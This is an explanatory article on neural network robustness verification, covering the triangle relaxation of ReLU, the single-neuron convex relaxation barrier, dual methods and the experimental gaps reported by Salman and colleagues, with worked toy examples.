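# The single-neuron convex relaxation barrier and multi-neuron relaxations in neural network verification

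## What does it mean to verify a neural network with a convex relaxation?

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set. Much of the research concerns the robustness of image classifiers. A classifier may label a picture correctly but, after very small changes to the pixels, give a different label with high confidence. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Testing can find adversarial examples but cannot prove that none exist. Verification can prove this, but the computing time it needs grows quickly with the size of the network. Many verifiers therefore work with a convex relaxation, a simpler mathematical object that includes everything the network can do and some things it cannot. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019)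 found that a large family of these relaxations shares a limit on precision, and much later work tries to overcome it.

### Robustness as a minimisation

A classifier f takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one score per class. The class with the highest score is its prediction. Take an image x that the network correctly assigns to class c, and suppose that an adversary may change every pixel by at most ε. The allowed inputs then form a box around x (the literature calls it an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε). The quantity of interest is the smallest margin by which class c beats any other class anywhere in the box:

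p* = min [ f_c(x′) − f_i(x′) ], over all x′ in the box and all classes i ≠ c.

If p* is positive, every allowed input keeps the label c, and if it is negative, the input that attains it is an adversarial example. Any proven positive lower bound on p* is enough to prove robustness, so a verifier does not need to compute p* exactly. The same form covers many properties besides robustness. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) express any Boolean combination of linear inequalities on the outputs as a few extra layers, so that the sign of a single global minimum determines whether the property holds.

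The minimum margin is hard to find because some neurons in the network can be nonlinear over the box of allowed inputs. A ReLU network alternates affine layers, which compute z = Wx + b with weight matrix W and bias vector b, with layers that apply ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to each entry of z. Each entry is the pre-activation of one neuron. Pre-activation bounds are proven lower and upper limits, l and u, on a neuron's pre-activation over the whole box. When l ≥ 0 the ReLU passes its input through unchanged, and when u ≤ 0 it always outputs zero. In both cases the neuron is linear on the box and is called stable. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, call the remaining neurons, those with l < 0 < u, unstable. If a network had no unstable neurons, the margin would be an affine function of the input, and its minimum could be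 found by setting each input coordinate to its lower or upper limit according to the sign of its coefficient.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it correctly decides every property, with a proof or a counterexample. A sound but incomplete verifier must sometimes answer "unknown" about a true property. Tjeng and colleagues note that the distinction is less sharp under a time limit, because a complete verifier that runs out of time also leaves the query undecided, although a longer limit lets it decide more queries. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) adopts a stricter sense of completeness for relaxations, which requires the bounds to be exact for every network.

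### Why exact answers are expensive

If we knew whether each unstable neuron was active (passing its value on) or inactive, the network would be affine on the corresponding part of the box. The minimisation would then be a linear program (LP), which means minimising a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Computers can solve LPs in polynomial time, but n unstable neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states.

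Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, gave the standard argument that no general shortcut is likely to exist, namely that finding a counterexample is NP-complete. They start from 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for a set of variables so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause is an "or" of three variables or their negations. Let an input of 1 stand for true and 0 for false. For a clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃, one ReLU suffices to compute

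1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which equals 1 if at least one entry is true and 0 if none is. Add up these values over all the clauses, and the total can reach the number of clauses exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore be a fast solver for 3-SAT, which few computer scientists believe possible.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) identified and repaired two gaps in the original proof. The proof put no limit on the size of the numbers in a counterexample, and its method for keeping inputs close to 0 or 1 also allowed an input of 1/2. The repaired proof shows that once the state of each ReLU has been guessed, the remaining problem is an LP, so verification takes polynomial time for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs. Without that bound, the problem is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer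 and a single output.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, but neither limiting a network to few inputs nor adding random noise to its weights is enough to rule out the hard cases. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo et al., 2025) shows that simple enumeration, whose running time has the input dimension in the exponent, is essentially optimal under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) adds Gaussian noise to every weight and bias and proves that no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial expected time for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP efficiently. Neither theorem implies that the networks people train are usually hard to verify.

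For those networks, exact verification often does work, and a common way to do it is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which is an LP in which some variables must be integers. For an unstable neuron with pre-activation z, output y and bounds l and u, Tjeng and colleagues add one binary variable a and require

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l·(1 − a),  a ∈ {0, 1}.

Setting a = 1 turns the last inequality into y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z gives y = z, the active state. Setting a = 0 gives y ≤ 0 and hence y = 0, the inactive state. Stable neurons need no binary variable, so tight pre-activation bounds shrink the problem before the search begins. On one handwritten-digit classifier, their solver averaged 3.52 seconds per image when it computed the bounds over the small box around the given image, and 57.96 seconds when it computed them over all valid images. The method could handle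 networks with over 100,000 ReLUs because so many of the neurons were stable.

Verification does not always finish, even with current tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won that year, on six image classifiers trained with methods meant to make them provably robust. With 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties, the verifier left 2,994 undecided. On the hardest of the six networks, it left 14.33% undecided.

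### Replacing the network by a convex set

A convex relaxation gives up exactness for speed. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The graph of a ReLU is not convex, because it contains the points (−1, 0) and (1, 1) but not their midpoint (0, 1/2). The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it. For a ReLU with input z between −1 and 1 and output y, the hull is the triangle given by y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ (z + 1)/2. Letting the binary variable a in the MILP take any value between 0 and 1 gives the same triangle.

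The convex relaxation replaces every unstable ReLU by its triangle and keeps the affine layers, since z = Wx + b is already linear. This gives an LP for each wrong class, with no integer variables. Its constraints are satisfied by every true state of the network, meaning an input together with the neuron values it produces, but also by many states that no input produces. Minimising over this larger set cannot raise the minimum, so the relaxed minimum is a valid lower bound on p*. If it is positive, the network is robust. If it is zero or negative, the result is inconclusive, because the minimum may occur at a state that no input produces.

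The loss comes from relaxing each neuron separately, not from convexity itself. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the set's convex hull, so an LP over the hull of all true joint states of the network would return p* exactly. But an efficient general method for constructing that hull would also solve an NP-hard problem efficiently. Single-neuron relaxations instead take the hull of one neuron's graph at a time, which is easy to compute. The set that satisfies all of these separate constraints is generally larger than the hull of the network's joint states.

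### A network with two neurons

A variant of a toy network from Bunel and colleagues, with one sign changed, is small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, and two hidden neurons with pre-activations z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. The output is

y = −ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂),

and the property to prove is that y > −5 for all allowed inputs.

The property is true. When both neurons are active, y = −(z₁ + z₂) = −2x₁, which is never below −4. When only one is active, y is the negative of its pre-activation, which is at most 4. So the true minimum is −4, which the network reaches, for example, at the input (2, 0).

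For the relaxation, note that both pre-activations range from −4 to 4. The upper side of each triangle is then ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 4)/2. Adding the two gives

y ≥ −(z₁ + 4)/2 − (z₂ + 4)/2 = −x₁ − 4 ≥ −6.

The LP reaches its minimum of −6 at the input (2, 0), where both pre-activations equal 2. A real ReLU would output 2 there, but the triangle allows each neuron to output 3. The true minimum is −4, and the gap of 2 is enough to make the proof fail. In the original version of the toy network, where z₂ = −x₁ − x₂, the same relaxation gives exactly −4. The two networks have identical triangles but differ in how their pre-activations vary together, which constraints on one neuron at a time do not capture.

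### Bounding from below, from above and by cases

Solving an LP for every neuron of a large network is slow, so most practical tools use bound propagation instead. The crudest kind is interval arithmetic, which computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, layer by layer. In the toy network, it finds that each ReLU lies between 0 and 4, which gives only y ≥ −8. Linear bound propagation keeps more information by giving each unstable ReLU one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound. The verifier then works backwards from the output, replacing each neuron with whichever bound is safe for the sign of its coefficient. This produces a lower bound on the margin that is linear in the input, so its minimum over the box is easy to compute. The derivation of −6 above is an example. To choose the linear bounds, the verifier needs l and u for every hidden neuron, which it finds by applying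 the same procedure to earlier layers first. The method uses one line below each ReLU, which is looser than the two that form the lower side of the triangle, so with the same pre-activation bounds its result can equal the LP's but cannot be tighter.

Gradient attacks give an upper bound on the minimum margin p*. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from an input in the box and repeatedly takes a step to lower the margin, moving back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step leaves the box. Every input it reaches has a margin of at least p*. If that margin is negative, the input is an adversarial example, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the network is robust. In the toy network, one long step from (1, 0) leads to (2, 0), where y = −4. The relaxation gives a lower bound of −6, so the true minimum is between −6 and −4. Salman and colleagues used PGD to measure the barrier, and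 found that the PGD upper bound on the smallest harmful perturbation was 1.5 to 5 times larger than the lower bound from the best relaxation in their family.

When the two bounds don't settle the question, branch-and-bound splits it into cases. In the toy network, the first neuron outputs zero when z₁ ≤ 0, and the triangle for the other neuron gives y ≥ −4, which is enough. When z₁ ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs z₁ exactly, but the relaxed minimum is still −6, now at the input (2, 2). Splitting this case on the sign of z₂ leaves two cases with no unstable neuron, each with a minimum of −4. The bounds in all three cases are now above −5, which completes the proof. In the general algorithm of Bunel and colleagues, the verifier drops any case whose lower bound is positive, stops if it finds a counterexample, and otherwise splits again, either on the state of a ReLU or by cutting the input box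 in two. Splitting on ReLUs must end because the relaxation is exact once every neuron has a fixed state, but it may take up to 2ⁿ cases.

The 2026 competition included tools at both ends of this range. Ladner and colleagues describe SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier that runs PGD, then bound propagation, and returns "unknown" if neither settles the question. It came ninth of thirteen. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation on graphics processors with branch-and-bound. The precision of the relaxation matters a good deal even for a complete verifier, because when a tighter lower bound settles a case, the verifier doesn't have to split it or check any of its subcases.

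## Why is the triangle the tightest convex bound on a single ReLU?

LP-based verifiers, bound propagation and branch-and-bound all rely on the triangle relaxation or on looser versions of it. For an unstable ReLU with pre-activation z between l and u, where l < 0 < u, the triangle consists of three linear inequalities on the output y:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The first two inequalities hold because max(0, z) is at least as large as both 0 and z. The right-hand side of the third is the line through the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). ReLU is convex, and a convex function never rises above the line segment between two points on its graph, so the third inequality holds everywhere between l and u.

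The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph. The boundary lines of its three inequalities meet at the corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), all of which lie on the graph. Any convex set that contains the graph must therefore contain these corners and the whole triangle. Since the triangle is convex and contains the graph, it is the graph's convex hull.

Salman and colleagues prove more generally that, for any bounded activation function, the convex hull of one neuron's graph is the region between the greatest convex function below the activation and the smallest concave function above it. ReLU is already convex, so it is its own lower boundary, and all of the triangle's looseness lies above the graph.

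The three inequalities come from Ehlers (2017), *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, which uses them to speed up an exact search. A SAT solver, which searches over true-or-false assignments, assigns states to some of the neurons. An LP that bounds the remaining neurons with triangles then checks whether those states could still lead to a counterexample. If the LP has no solution, the solver can discard every full assignment that includes those states.

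The triangle is the tightest convex bound among constraints that relate y to z alone, for fixed l and u. Inequalities that relate y to the neuron's individual inputs can be tighter, and so can a triangle built from tighter pre-activation bounds.

### The size of the error

At a given z, the height of the triangle is the largest error that the relaxation permits in y. For z ≤ 0 this height is u(z − l)/(u − l), which grows with z. For z ≥ 0, subtracting z from the upper line leaves −l(u − z)/(u − l), which shrinks as z grows. The largest error therefore occurs at z = 0, where it equals

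−ul/(u − l).

The side of the triangle along the z-axis has length −l, and the opposite corner has height u, so the area is −ul/2.

In the toy network with two hidden neurons, both pre-activations ranged from −4 to 4, so each triangle has a maximum error of 2 and an area of 8. If the range were −1 to 4, the error would fall to 0.8 and the area to 2. The maximum error is always less than the smaller of −l and u, and at least half of it. A neuron whose range extends only slightly past zero on one side therefore adds little error, even when the range is wide on the other side.

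These formulas show why verifiers work so hard to tighten l and u. Ehlers starts with interval arithmetic, builds the triangles, and then uses the LP to minimise and maximise each neuron's value. The new bounds give smaller triangles, which can tighten the bounds again, so the verifier can repeat the process. The verifier also adds to the LP the conditions that a counterexample would have to meet, which tightens the bounds further. Errors compound in a deep network because loose bounds in one layer enlarge its triangles, which loosens the bounds in later layers.

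The same reasoning applies to the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope γ instead of setting them to zero. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (2023) gives the corresponding triangle, whose upper line runs from (l, γl) to (u, u). This triangle's largest error is 1 − γ times that of the ordinary ReLU's triangle.

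The tightest bound is easier to misidentify for a neuron with several inputs. Max pooling outputs the largest of a group of values. Salman and colleagues point out that Ehlers's linear constraints for it are not optimal, although he describes them as the tightest. For two inputs between 0 and 1, his upper constraint allows an output of 2 when both inputs equal 1, because it uses only the inputs' lower limits. Using the upper limits would exclude that output.

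### One line below instead of two

Bound propagation is simple when each neuron has one lower line and one upper line, because a sum of lines is again a line. Keeping both lower sides of the triangle multiplies the number of combinations. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) notes that the number of constraints on an activation can then grow exponentially with the depth of the network. With one line on each side, bounding every layer in turn takes a number of backward steps that grows only quadratically with depth.

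Faster methods therefore keep the triangle's upper line and replace its two lower sides by

y ≥ αz, with α between 0 and 1.

Adding α times y ≥ z to 1 − α times y ≥ 0 gives y ≥ αz, so every point of the triangle satisfies this inequality. The one-line relaxation therefore contains the triangle and cannot give a tighter bound than the triangle LP with the same l and u.

The slope α also appears in the dual of the triangle LP, a maximisation problem in which every feasible solution gives a lower bound on the LP's minimum. Wong and Kolter (2017) derived this dual in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* and used it to train provably robust classifiers. The dual has one free number α per unstable neuron, which corresponds to the slope of the lower line. Any choice of slopes gives a valid bound, and the best choice recovers the LP's minimum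 exactly, because an LP and its dual have the same optimum. Wong and Kolter avoid searching for the best slopes by setting α = u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one.

The verifiers Fast-Lin, DeepZ and Neurify use this parallel line too. DeepPoly and CROWN, which Baader and colleagues describe as mathematically identical, choose the slope neuron by neuron. The usual rule, as *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (2020) describes it for DeepPoly, is to take 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines. That area is

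−ul/2 + αl²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2.

The first term is the area of the triangle, and the other two are the areas that the single line adds to the left and right of zero. The expression is linear in α, so the area for slopes from 0 to 1 is smallest at 0 or 1. The rule uses slope 1 when u > −l and slope 0 when u < −l.

But a small area does not guarantee a good bound. For z between −1 and 3, the function ReLU(z) − z/2 has a true minimum of 0, at z = 0. Replacing ReLU(z) by αz gives (α − 1/2)z, which is easy to minimise over this range.

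| Lower side of the relaxation | Area | Area for −1 ≤ z ≤ 3 | Lower bound on ReLU(z) − z/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z (triangle) | −ul/2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| y ≥ z | −l(u − l)/2 | 2 | −0.5 |
| y ≥ uz/(u − l), here 0.75z | −ul | 3 | −0.25 |
| y ≥ z/2 | (u − l)²/4 | 4 | 0 |
| y ≥ 0 | u(u − l)/2 | 6 | −1.5 |

The area rule selects slope 1, which gives a smaller area than the parallel line but a worse bound. Slope 1/2 matches the triangle's bound, but only because it suits this function. For ReLU(z) alone, slope 0 gives the exact minimum of 0, while slope 1/2 gives −0.5. The lower line matters only for neurons that enter the bound with a positive coefficient. In the toy network both coefficients were negative, so the bound of −6 came entirely from the upper lines, and changing the lower slopes could not have improved it.

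### A whole layer over a box

The triangle is the convex hull of a single neuron's graph. Salman and colleagues prove that the hull of an entire ReLU layer's graph is no tighter than the separate triangles combined if the pre-activations range over a box, meaning that every combination of values within their separate limits can occur. A point then belongs to the layer's hull exactly when each neuron's input and output satisfy that neuron's own three inequalities. Their Proposition B.3 covers any layer in which no two outputs share an input, including max pooling over non-overlapping windows.

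To prove this for two neurons, we take any point from each triangle. The first is a weighted average of points pᵢ on the first neuron's graph, with weights λᵢ, and the second is a weighted average of points qⱼ on the second neuron's graph, with weights μⱼ. We pair every pᵢ with every qⱼ and give each pair the weight λᵢμⱼ. These weights add up to 1, and the weighted average of the pairs is the combination of the two chosen points. Because the domain is a box, each pair is a state that the layer can take. The combined point therefore lies in the convex hull of the layer's joint graph, so no valid linear constraint on the two neurons could remove it.

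The proof fails if some of the pairs cannot occur. Treating neurons jointly can therefore help only when their pre-activations are correlated, so that the true domain is smaller than the box. This is normal in a trained network. Even in the first layer, the pre-activations fill a box only if each input coordinate affects at most one neuron, whereas in a fully connected layer every pixel can affect every neuron.

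The toy network is an example, because its pre-activations z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ satisfy |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 4, which describes a diamond with half the area of the box. The triangle LP includes the equations for z₁ and z₂, so it excludes pre-activations outside the diamond, but its triangles are computed from the box. At z₁ = z₂ = 2, they allow both neurons to output 3. This state can arise only as an average of states at the corners of the box, which all lie outside the diamond.

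Let y₁ and y₂ be the outputs of the two neurons. Over the diamond, their sum is at most 4. Adding the inequality y₁ + y₂ ≤ 4 to the LP raises the lower bound on the network's output, −y₁ − y₂, from −6 to the exact value of −4. A verifier that used only the box could not add this inequality, because the box contains the point z₁ = z₂ = 4, where the sum is 8.

Correlated ReLU inputs don't always make the triangles lose precision, though. In the original toy network of Bunel and colleagues, z₂ = −z₁, so the true domain is a line segment, yet the triangles give the exact minimum. As one upper line rises, the other falls by the same amount, so their sum stays at 4. Whether the triangles lose precision depends on the function being minimised as well as the domain. Salman and colleagues had to measure the loss of precision on trained networks by experiment.

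### Two identical neurons

Mao and colleagues illustrate the effect of correlation with an even smaller network,

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1.

The output is always 0. Call the outputs of the two neurons c and d, so that f = c − d. The triangles require both c and d to lie between max(0, x) and (x + 1)/2, but nothing requires them to be equal. At x = 0, the LP can set c = 1/2 and d = 0, which gives an output of 0.5, or the reverse, which gives −0.5. The difference between c and d cannot exceed the height of the triangle, which is 1/2, so the relaxation returns the range [−0.5, 0.5]. One-line methods with slope 0 or 1 return [−1, 1], the same as interval arithmetic.

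Both pre-activations equal x, so their true domain is the diagonal of the box. Every point on the diagonal satisfies c = d, a linear constraint that involves both neurons. The joint hull includes this constraint, so the output range becomes exactly 0. The constraint does not hold over the full box, for instance when one pre-activation is 1 and the other is −1. If the network multiplied its output by 100, the triangles would give [−50, 50], while the joint constraint would still give 0.

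A verifier could avoid this error by merging identical neurons before it starts, but that would not help with neurons that are only similar. For example, the true range of ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.1) on the same inputs is [−0.1, 0], but the triangles give [−0.55, 0.45], which is as wide as before. If c = ReLU(x) and d = ReLU(x + 0.1), adding the inequalities d ≥ c and d ≤ c + 0.1, which link the two neurons, recovers the exact range.

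## How large a gap does the best per-neuron relaxation leave?

Salman and colleagues proved that most fast verifiers of the time have the same limit, however they formulate the problem. To measure how much precision the triangles lose on trained networks, they then computed this limit for several dozen image classifiers and compared it with attacks and exact verification.

### One family of verifiers

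Salman and colleagues' framework keeps the affine equations of each layer and replaces the nonconvex constraint y = σ(z), where σ is the activation function, by

σ_low(z) ≤ y ≤ σ_up(z),

where σ_low is any convex function that stays below σ between the pre-activation bounds l and u, and σ_up is any concave function that stays above it. Every such pair gives a convex problem whose minimum is a valid lower bound on the true margin. Verifiers in this family differ in the pair they use and in how precisely they solve the resulting problem. They also differ in how they find l and u, which requires solving the same kind of problem for each hidden neuron.

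Fast-Lin, DeepZ, Neurify, CROWN and DeepPoly belong to the family. They bound each activation function with one line on each side and solve the problem greedily, choosing the lines for each neuron without considering the others. Interval arithmetic is the crudest member. Wong and Kolter's algorithm is derived from the dual problem, but with their choice of slopes it gives the same bounds as Fast-Lin. The framework also covers sigmoid and tanh activations, max pooling, convolutions and skip connections.

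The tightest member of the family uses the convex hull of each neuron's graph, which for a ReLU is the triangle. Salman and colleagues call it the optimal layer-wise convex relaxation, which in a ReLU network means the best single-neuron relaxation. The convex hull of the whole network's states is smaller, even in the toy network with one hidden layer.

### Why the dual problem has the same limit

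Some verifiers work with a dual problem instead. To form it, we drop the constraints and add a penalty for each violation, equal to a multiplier times the size of the violation. True network states violate no constraints and so incur no penalty, which means the new minimum cannot exceed the true one. Any multipliers therefore give a valid lower bound, and the dual problem is to find the multipliers that give the highest bound.

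Wong and Kolter took the dual of the relaxed problem. In *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) took the dual of the original nonconvex problem, which keeps the true activation functions. Two theorems by Salman and colleagues together show that neither dual gains any precision, even though the second never replaces a ReLU by a triangle.

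Their Theorem 4.1 shows that the best value of the relaxed problem's dual equals the relaxed minimum (strong duality), as long as neither σ_low nor σ_up becomes infinitely steep between l and u. This is a textbook fact for LPs, but the theorem also covers relaxations with curved sides, such as the one for tanh. The usual proof for convex problems assumes Slater's condition, which requires a point that satisfies every inequality with room to spare, and such a point may not exist here. For example, if a neuron has zero weights and a bias of −1, and the verifier uses the loose limits −1 and 1, the pre-activation is always −1. The triangle has no height there, so no output lies strictly between its sides. Salman and colleagues instead prove that a small shift in the constraints can lower the minimum by at most a fixed multiple of the shift, and derive strong duality from that.

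By Theorem 4.2, the dual of the original problem gives the same bound as the dual of the best relaxation. The reason is that, once the multipliers are fixed, the minimisation separates into one small problem per neuron:

minimise μz − λσ(z) over l ≤ z ≤ u,

where μ and λ are multipliers. The expression is linear in the point (z, σ(z)), and a linear function has the same minimum over a graph as over the graph's convex hull. Replacing the ReLU's graph by the triangle therefore changes nothing. Dvijotham and colleagues had already proved for ReLU networks that their dual is equivalent to the dual of Ehlers's LP. The later theorem extends this to step functions, sigmoid, tanh, polynomials and max pooling over disjoint windows.

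The toy network with z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ shows the effect. Its output is −ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), and its true minimum is −4. Give the equations for z₁ and z₂ a multiplier of 1/2 each. The quantity to minimise becomes

[z₁/2 − ReLU(z₁)] + [z₂/2 − ReLU(z₂)] − x₁,

where z₁, z₂ and x₁ now vary independently within their limits. Each bracket has a minimum of −2, which it reaches at both z = −4 and z = 4. The last term has a minimum of −2 as well, so the total is −6, and no other multipliers give a higher bound. The calculation uses the exact ReLU throughout, yet it returns the triangle LP's answer.

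Dual methods have practical advantages. The dual of the original problem has no constraints on its multipliers, and a verifier can stop the search at any time and still have a valid bound. Salman and colleagues recommend this dual for activation functions whose best relaxation has curved sides. But for given pre-activation bounds, no method in the family, primal or dual, can give a higher lower bound than the best relaxation does.

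### Computing the limit

The limit depends on l and u, so measuring it requires the tightest bounds the family can provide. The procedure that Salman and colleagues call LP-ALL finds these bounds layer by layer. For each hidden neuron, it uses an LP solver to minimise and maximise the pre-activation, subject to the triangle constraints of all earlier layers. The resulting bounds determine the neuron's own triangle. After bounding every hidden neuron, it solves a final LP for each wrong class.

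LP-ALL was compared with two procedures that need less computation. LP-GREEDY is Wong and Kolter's algorithm, which uses fixed slopes throughout and never calls an LP solver. LP-LAST takes its pre-activation bounds from LP-GREEDY and solves only the final LPs exactly.

LP-ALL requires a great deal of computation. Salman and colleagues estimate that a network with 10,000 neurons needs roughly 100,000 LPs for ten images, which would take about 11 days on one processor at ten seconds per LP. The LPs can run in parallel within a layer because its neurons don't depend on one another. The study solved around 100 million LPs on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes, using more than 22 CPU-years. LP-ALL is too slow for practical verification, but the result shows the most that a faster method of the same kind could gain.

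LP-ALL is the best procedure within the framework, but the triangle relaxation could be used better outside it. LP-ALL computes each neuron's bounds l and u from the earlier layers alone, while Ehlers tightens them by adding the conditions a counterexample must satisfy.

The test networks classified either handwritten digits (MNIST) or small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). Some were trained normally. Others were trained adversarially, on altered images that PGD found during training. The rest were trained with Wong and Kolter's robust method, which minimises a provable upper bound on the loss and so favours networks that their relaxation can verify.

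### How many robust images go uncertified

The first experiment measured robust error on MNIST, the share of test images that the network misclassifies with or without an allowed perturbation. PGD gives a lower bound on robust error, because each successful attack finds such an image. A verifier gives an upper bound, because it rules out the images it certifies. An exact MILP solver would give the true value if it finished, but Salman and colleagues stopped it after 3,600 seconds, so it often gave only a range of possible values.

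All but one of the networks below have two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The exception has one hidden layer of 500.

| Training | ε | PGD, lower bound | MILP, range or exact value | LP-ALL, upper bound | LP-GREEDY, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Adversarial, one hidden layer | 0.1 | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 60.14% | 67.50% |
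| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 53.37% | 53.37–94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% |
| For verification | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| For verification | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

On the adversarially trained network with two hidden layers at ε = 0.1, LP-GREEDY certifies 28.66% of the test images and LP-ALL certifies 38.41%, so the extra computation gains less than ten percentage points. MILP proves that at least 65.63% of the images are robust. The best single-neuron relaxation therefore fails to certify robust images that make up at least 27% of the test set. The true figure could be as high as 45%, because MILP left many images undecided.

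This uncertainty matters more in some rows than in others. For the network with ordinary training at ε = 0.05, the MILP range is 53.37% to 94.04%, so LP-ALL may overstate the robust error by as little as about 4 points or as much as about 45. At ε = 0.02 the range is narrow, and LP-ALL overstates the robust error by at least 12.9 points.

Triangle relaxations can leave a large gap even when the pre-activation bounds are exact. In the network with one hidden layer, the pre-activations are affine functions of the pixels, so their bounds over the box are exact and no error can build up from layer to layer. LP-ALL still overstates this network's robust error by at least 29 points.

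Training for verification makes the gap much smaller. At ε = 0.1, MILP finishes on every image and the LP-ALL bound is 2.79 points above the exact value, compared with at least 27 points for the adversarially trained network of the same size. At ε = 0.3 the gap falls to 0.32 points, but the network misclassifies 39.22% of the unaltered images, so a tight bound on its robust error is of limited use.

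These networks are very small, with 200 or 500 hidden neurons. They had to be this small for MILP to provide a useful comparison, and even then MILP often ran out of time. The experiment therefore cannot show how many robust images the best relaxation would miss on a large modern classifier.

### How far the certified radius falls short

The second experiment included larger networks and did not use an exact solver. For each image, Salman and colleagues estimated the minimum adversarial distortion, the radius ε of the largest box that contains no adversarial example. They got an upper bound by searching for the smallest radius at which PGD succeeded, and a lower bound from each relaxation by searching for the largest radius it could certify. They used only ten images from each dataset because LP-ALL must re-solve all its LPs for every radius it tries.

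The table gives some of the MNIST results for networks with two or nine hidden layers of 100 neurons. The radii are means over the ten images. The last column gives the median share of the PGD radius that LP-ALL could not certify. When this share is 33%, the PGD radius is 1.5 times the certified radius. At 50% it is twice as large, and at 80% it is five times as large.

| Hidden layers | Training | LP-GREEDY | LP-ALL | PGD | Median share uncertified |
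|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ordinary | 0.0142 | 0.0158 | 0.0281 | 46% |
| 2 | Adversarial | 0.0417 | 0.0438 | 0.0812 | 33% |
| 2 | For verification | 0.0815 | 0.0853 | 0.1181 | 21% |
| 9 | Ordinary | 0.0114 | 0.0142 | 0.0314 | 57% |
| 9 | Adversarial | 0.0194 | 0.0254 | 0.0946 | 64% |
| 9 | For verification | 0.0683 | 0.0740 | 0.1039 | 26% |

For the deep adversarially trained network, the mean certified radius is almost a third larger with LP-ALL than with LP-GREEDY, but the PGD radius is still nearly four times the LP-ALL radius. Most of the improvement over LP-GREEDY comes from tighter bounds on hidden neurons, since LP-LAST, which lacks them, reaches a mean radius of only 0.0211. For a network with nine layers of 500 neurons and the same training, the median uncertified share rises to 79%.

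On MNIST, Salman and colleagues report PGD radii 1.5 to 5 times the certified radii for all networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times for networks trained for verification. On CIFAR-10, they report a factor of 1.5 to 2 for all networks, although their median results for LP-ALL give factors of about 1.3 to 2.1.

Training for verification brings no consistent advantage on CIFAR-10 in this experiment. The uncertified share is 32% to 43% for networks trained for verification and 25% to 52% for the others. This may be because the search goes well beyond the training radius of 8/255 (about 0.031). LP-ALL certifies mean radii from 0.049 to 0.087 on the networks trained for verification.

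Untrained networks with random weights also have gaps. Salman and colleagues put these at a factor of 2 to 3, and the medians for individual networks range from about 1.7 to 4.1. The gap therefore does not depend on anything specific to ordinary or adversarial training.

All these factors are upper limits on what the relaxation loses, because PGD may miss a closer adversarial example. The true radius would then be smaller than the PGD radius, and part of the gap would come from the attack. The search for the LP-ALL and LP-LAST radii had a tolerance of 5% of the LP-GREEDY radius, so small differences between the procedures mean little. The robust-error experiment is stronger evidence against the relaxation itself, because MILP proved that many of the uncertified images were robust.

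### Where the precision goes

Salman and colleagues name three possible sources of looseness. One is that the verifier builds its triangles over a box, which discards correlations within a layer. In the network with one hidden layer, all the pre-activation bounds were tight, so the lost correlations must explain the gap there.

Another explanation is recursion, in which loose bounds in early layers loosen the bounds in later ones. The results for nine hidden layers fit this explanation, but networks of different depth also learn different functions, and the experiment did not isolate the effect of recursion.

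The remaining source is specific to ReLU networks. Each unstable neuron that a verifier relaxes adds some error, which branch-and-bound can remove by splitting on that neuron's state.

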